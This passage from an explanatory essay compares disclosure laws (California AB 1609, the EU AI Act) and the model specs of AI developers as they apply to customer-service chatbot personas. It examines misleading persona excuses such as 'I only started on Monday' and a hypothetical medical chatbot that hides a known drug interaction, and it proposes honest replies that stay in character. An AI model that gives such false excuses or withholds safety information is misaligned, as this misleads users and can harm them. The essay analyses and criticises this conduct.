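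A separate law for customer service chatbots, signed by the governor on 28 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reprints the text. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose what it is if a reasonable person would probably be misled. They must also let customers ask for a human agent, and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or arrange a call within one business day. Penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one.

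The right to reach a person helps Danny's customer more than a label does. A visible "Talk to someone" button would have shown her that she could ask somebody else, without mentioning Danny's biography, but she would still have had to think her question was worth asking again.

In April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued measures on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents them as rules for companions and emotional interaction. By that description, the measures, like SB 243, are aimed more at companion chatbots than at a chatbot that answers questions about drills.

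### "I only started on Monday"

If Danny's label is clear and he admits to being an AI whenever anyone asks, the shop has to answer only for his excuse, "Sorry, I only started on Monday and nobody's shown me the batteries yet."

| Rule | What it asks of Danny's shop | Does it reach the excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A clear notice by the first message, and an honest answer when asked what he is | No |
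| California's older bot law | Disclosure that he is a bot, if he would otherwise mislead customers to win a sale | No |
| SB 243 | Nothing, because he only does customer service | No |
| AB 1609, for very large businesses | No claim that he is human, and a way to reach staff | Possibly |

It is uncertain whether AB 1609 permits this persona. Its ban on representing a chatbot as human is separate from its duty to disclose and has no exception for labelled chatbots. A prosecutor could argue that mentioning a first week at work presents the chatbot as human, because only people have one. The shop would reply that no reasonable customer takes a labelled cartoon's remark as a claim to be human, and this seems the more natural reading.

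Even if the prosecutor won, the shop could change the line to "I was only installed on Monday". The chatbot would not be claiming to be human, but the line would still be false, because it was installed two years earlier. The new line would satisfy all four rules and leave the customer with the same wrong belief about why she got no answer.

Broader laws might apply to it. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system that complies with Article 50 can still be unlawful in other respects. Article 5 of the same Act bans deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. An unnecessary battery falls well short of significant harm. Ruth's excuse comes closer if a patient then takes two medicines that interact badly, though the clinic could point out that she never told him they were safe.

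EU consumer law also forbids traders to mislead customers into purchases they wouldn't otherwise have made. Danny's customer could claim that this happened to her, but the claim would be difficult to make because his excuse was false only about the chatbot, not about the drill or the battery.

### What AI developers ask of their models

If Danny runs on a language model, the model's developer may have its own rules about personas. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows a business to give the model another name and personality. The model must not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know. It must also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere.

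That last requirement helps users who would otherwise conclude that no answer exists, a problem the disclosure laws mostly ignore. Danny's excuse only partly meets it. The customer learns that he can't help with batteries, but his "yet" encourages her to wait for him instead of looking elsewhere. Danny may keep the reason to himself, but that doesn't entitle him to make one up. The constitution does exempt role-play from its honesty rules, because both sides understand that such statements aren't sincere. That exemption covers Danny only if his customer recognised "Monday" as part of the act, and she took it as a hint about the software.

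The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks a model to be forthright when it knows it can't do what the user wants. It also treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding, though other instructions can modify this default. If Ruth's model knows about a dangerous interaction and says only that her course hasn't reached it, that answer would be hard to reconcile with the default. Rules like these apply to what a model writes, not to a line that the shop's staff wrote in advance for a simpler program.

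### An honest reply that stays in character

A writer can check an excuse by replacing the character with the program and seeing whether the sentence is still true. In Danny's excuse, "I only started on Monday" becomes "the shop installed this program on Monday", which is false. "Nobody's shown me the batteries" becomes "nobody has given this program any information about batteries", which is true. "Yet" falsely implies that somebody is going to.

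Cutting the false parts leaves room for directions: "Sorry, nobody's shown me the batteries. They're listed in the drill's manual on the maker's website, or you can ask at the counter." Danny still sounds like the most junior person in the shop, but the customer now knows roughly why he can't answer and has two places to find the answer.

Asked the price of a telegram to Leeds, Agnes might reply, "I've no Leeds rates at my counter. The reading room upstairs keeps the old tariff books." Her counter stands for the museum's files, which really do lack the price. The reading room and the tariff books have to exist.

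Ruth's wording needs more care because it depends on the software. If she is a keyword program with no information about medicines, "my course hasn't covered that" translates into something true. If she is a language model instructed not to give such advice, the same sentence is false, since the model may well be able to answer. "I'm not allowed to advise on medicines. Please check with a pharmacist before you take the painkiller" is true of both the student and the program, so it needs no translation, like DOCTOR's claim to speak only English.

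A weakness of the check is that it tests the sentence but not how the reader interprets it. A customer might still hear "nobody's shown me the batteries" as a complaint about the shop's training. But she would know where the manual is, so the misunderstanding wouldn't harm her.

If she asks whether Danny is a real person, the chatbot can follow the pattern that Gausen and colleagues suggest: "No, I'm an AI, and Danny is a character the shop made up. I'm happy to carry on as him." If she asks for the real reason Danny doesn't know about batteries, the chatbot should also step out of character and say that the shop gave it only the catalogue, although no disclosure rule requires this.
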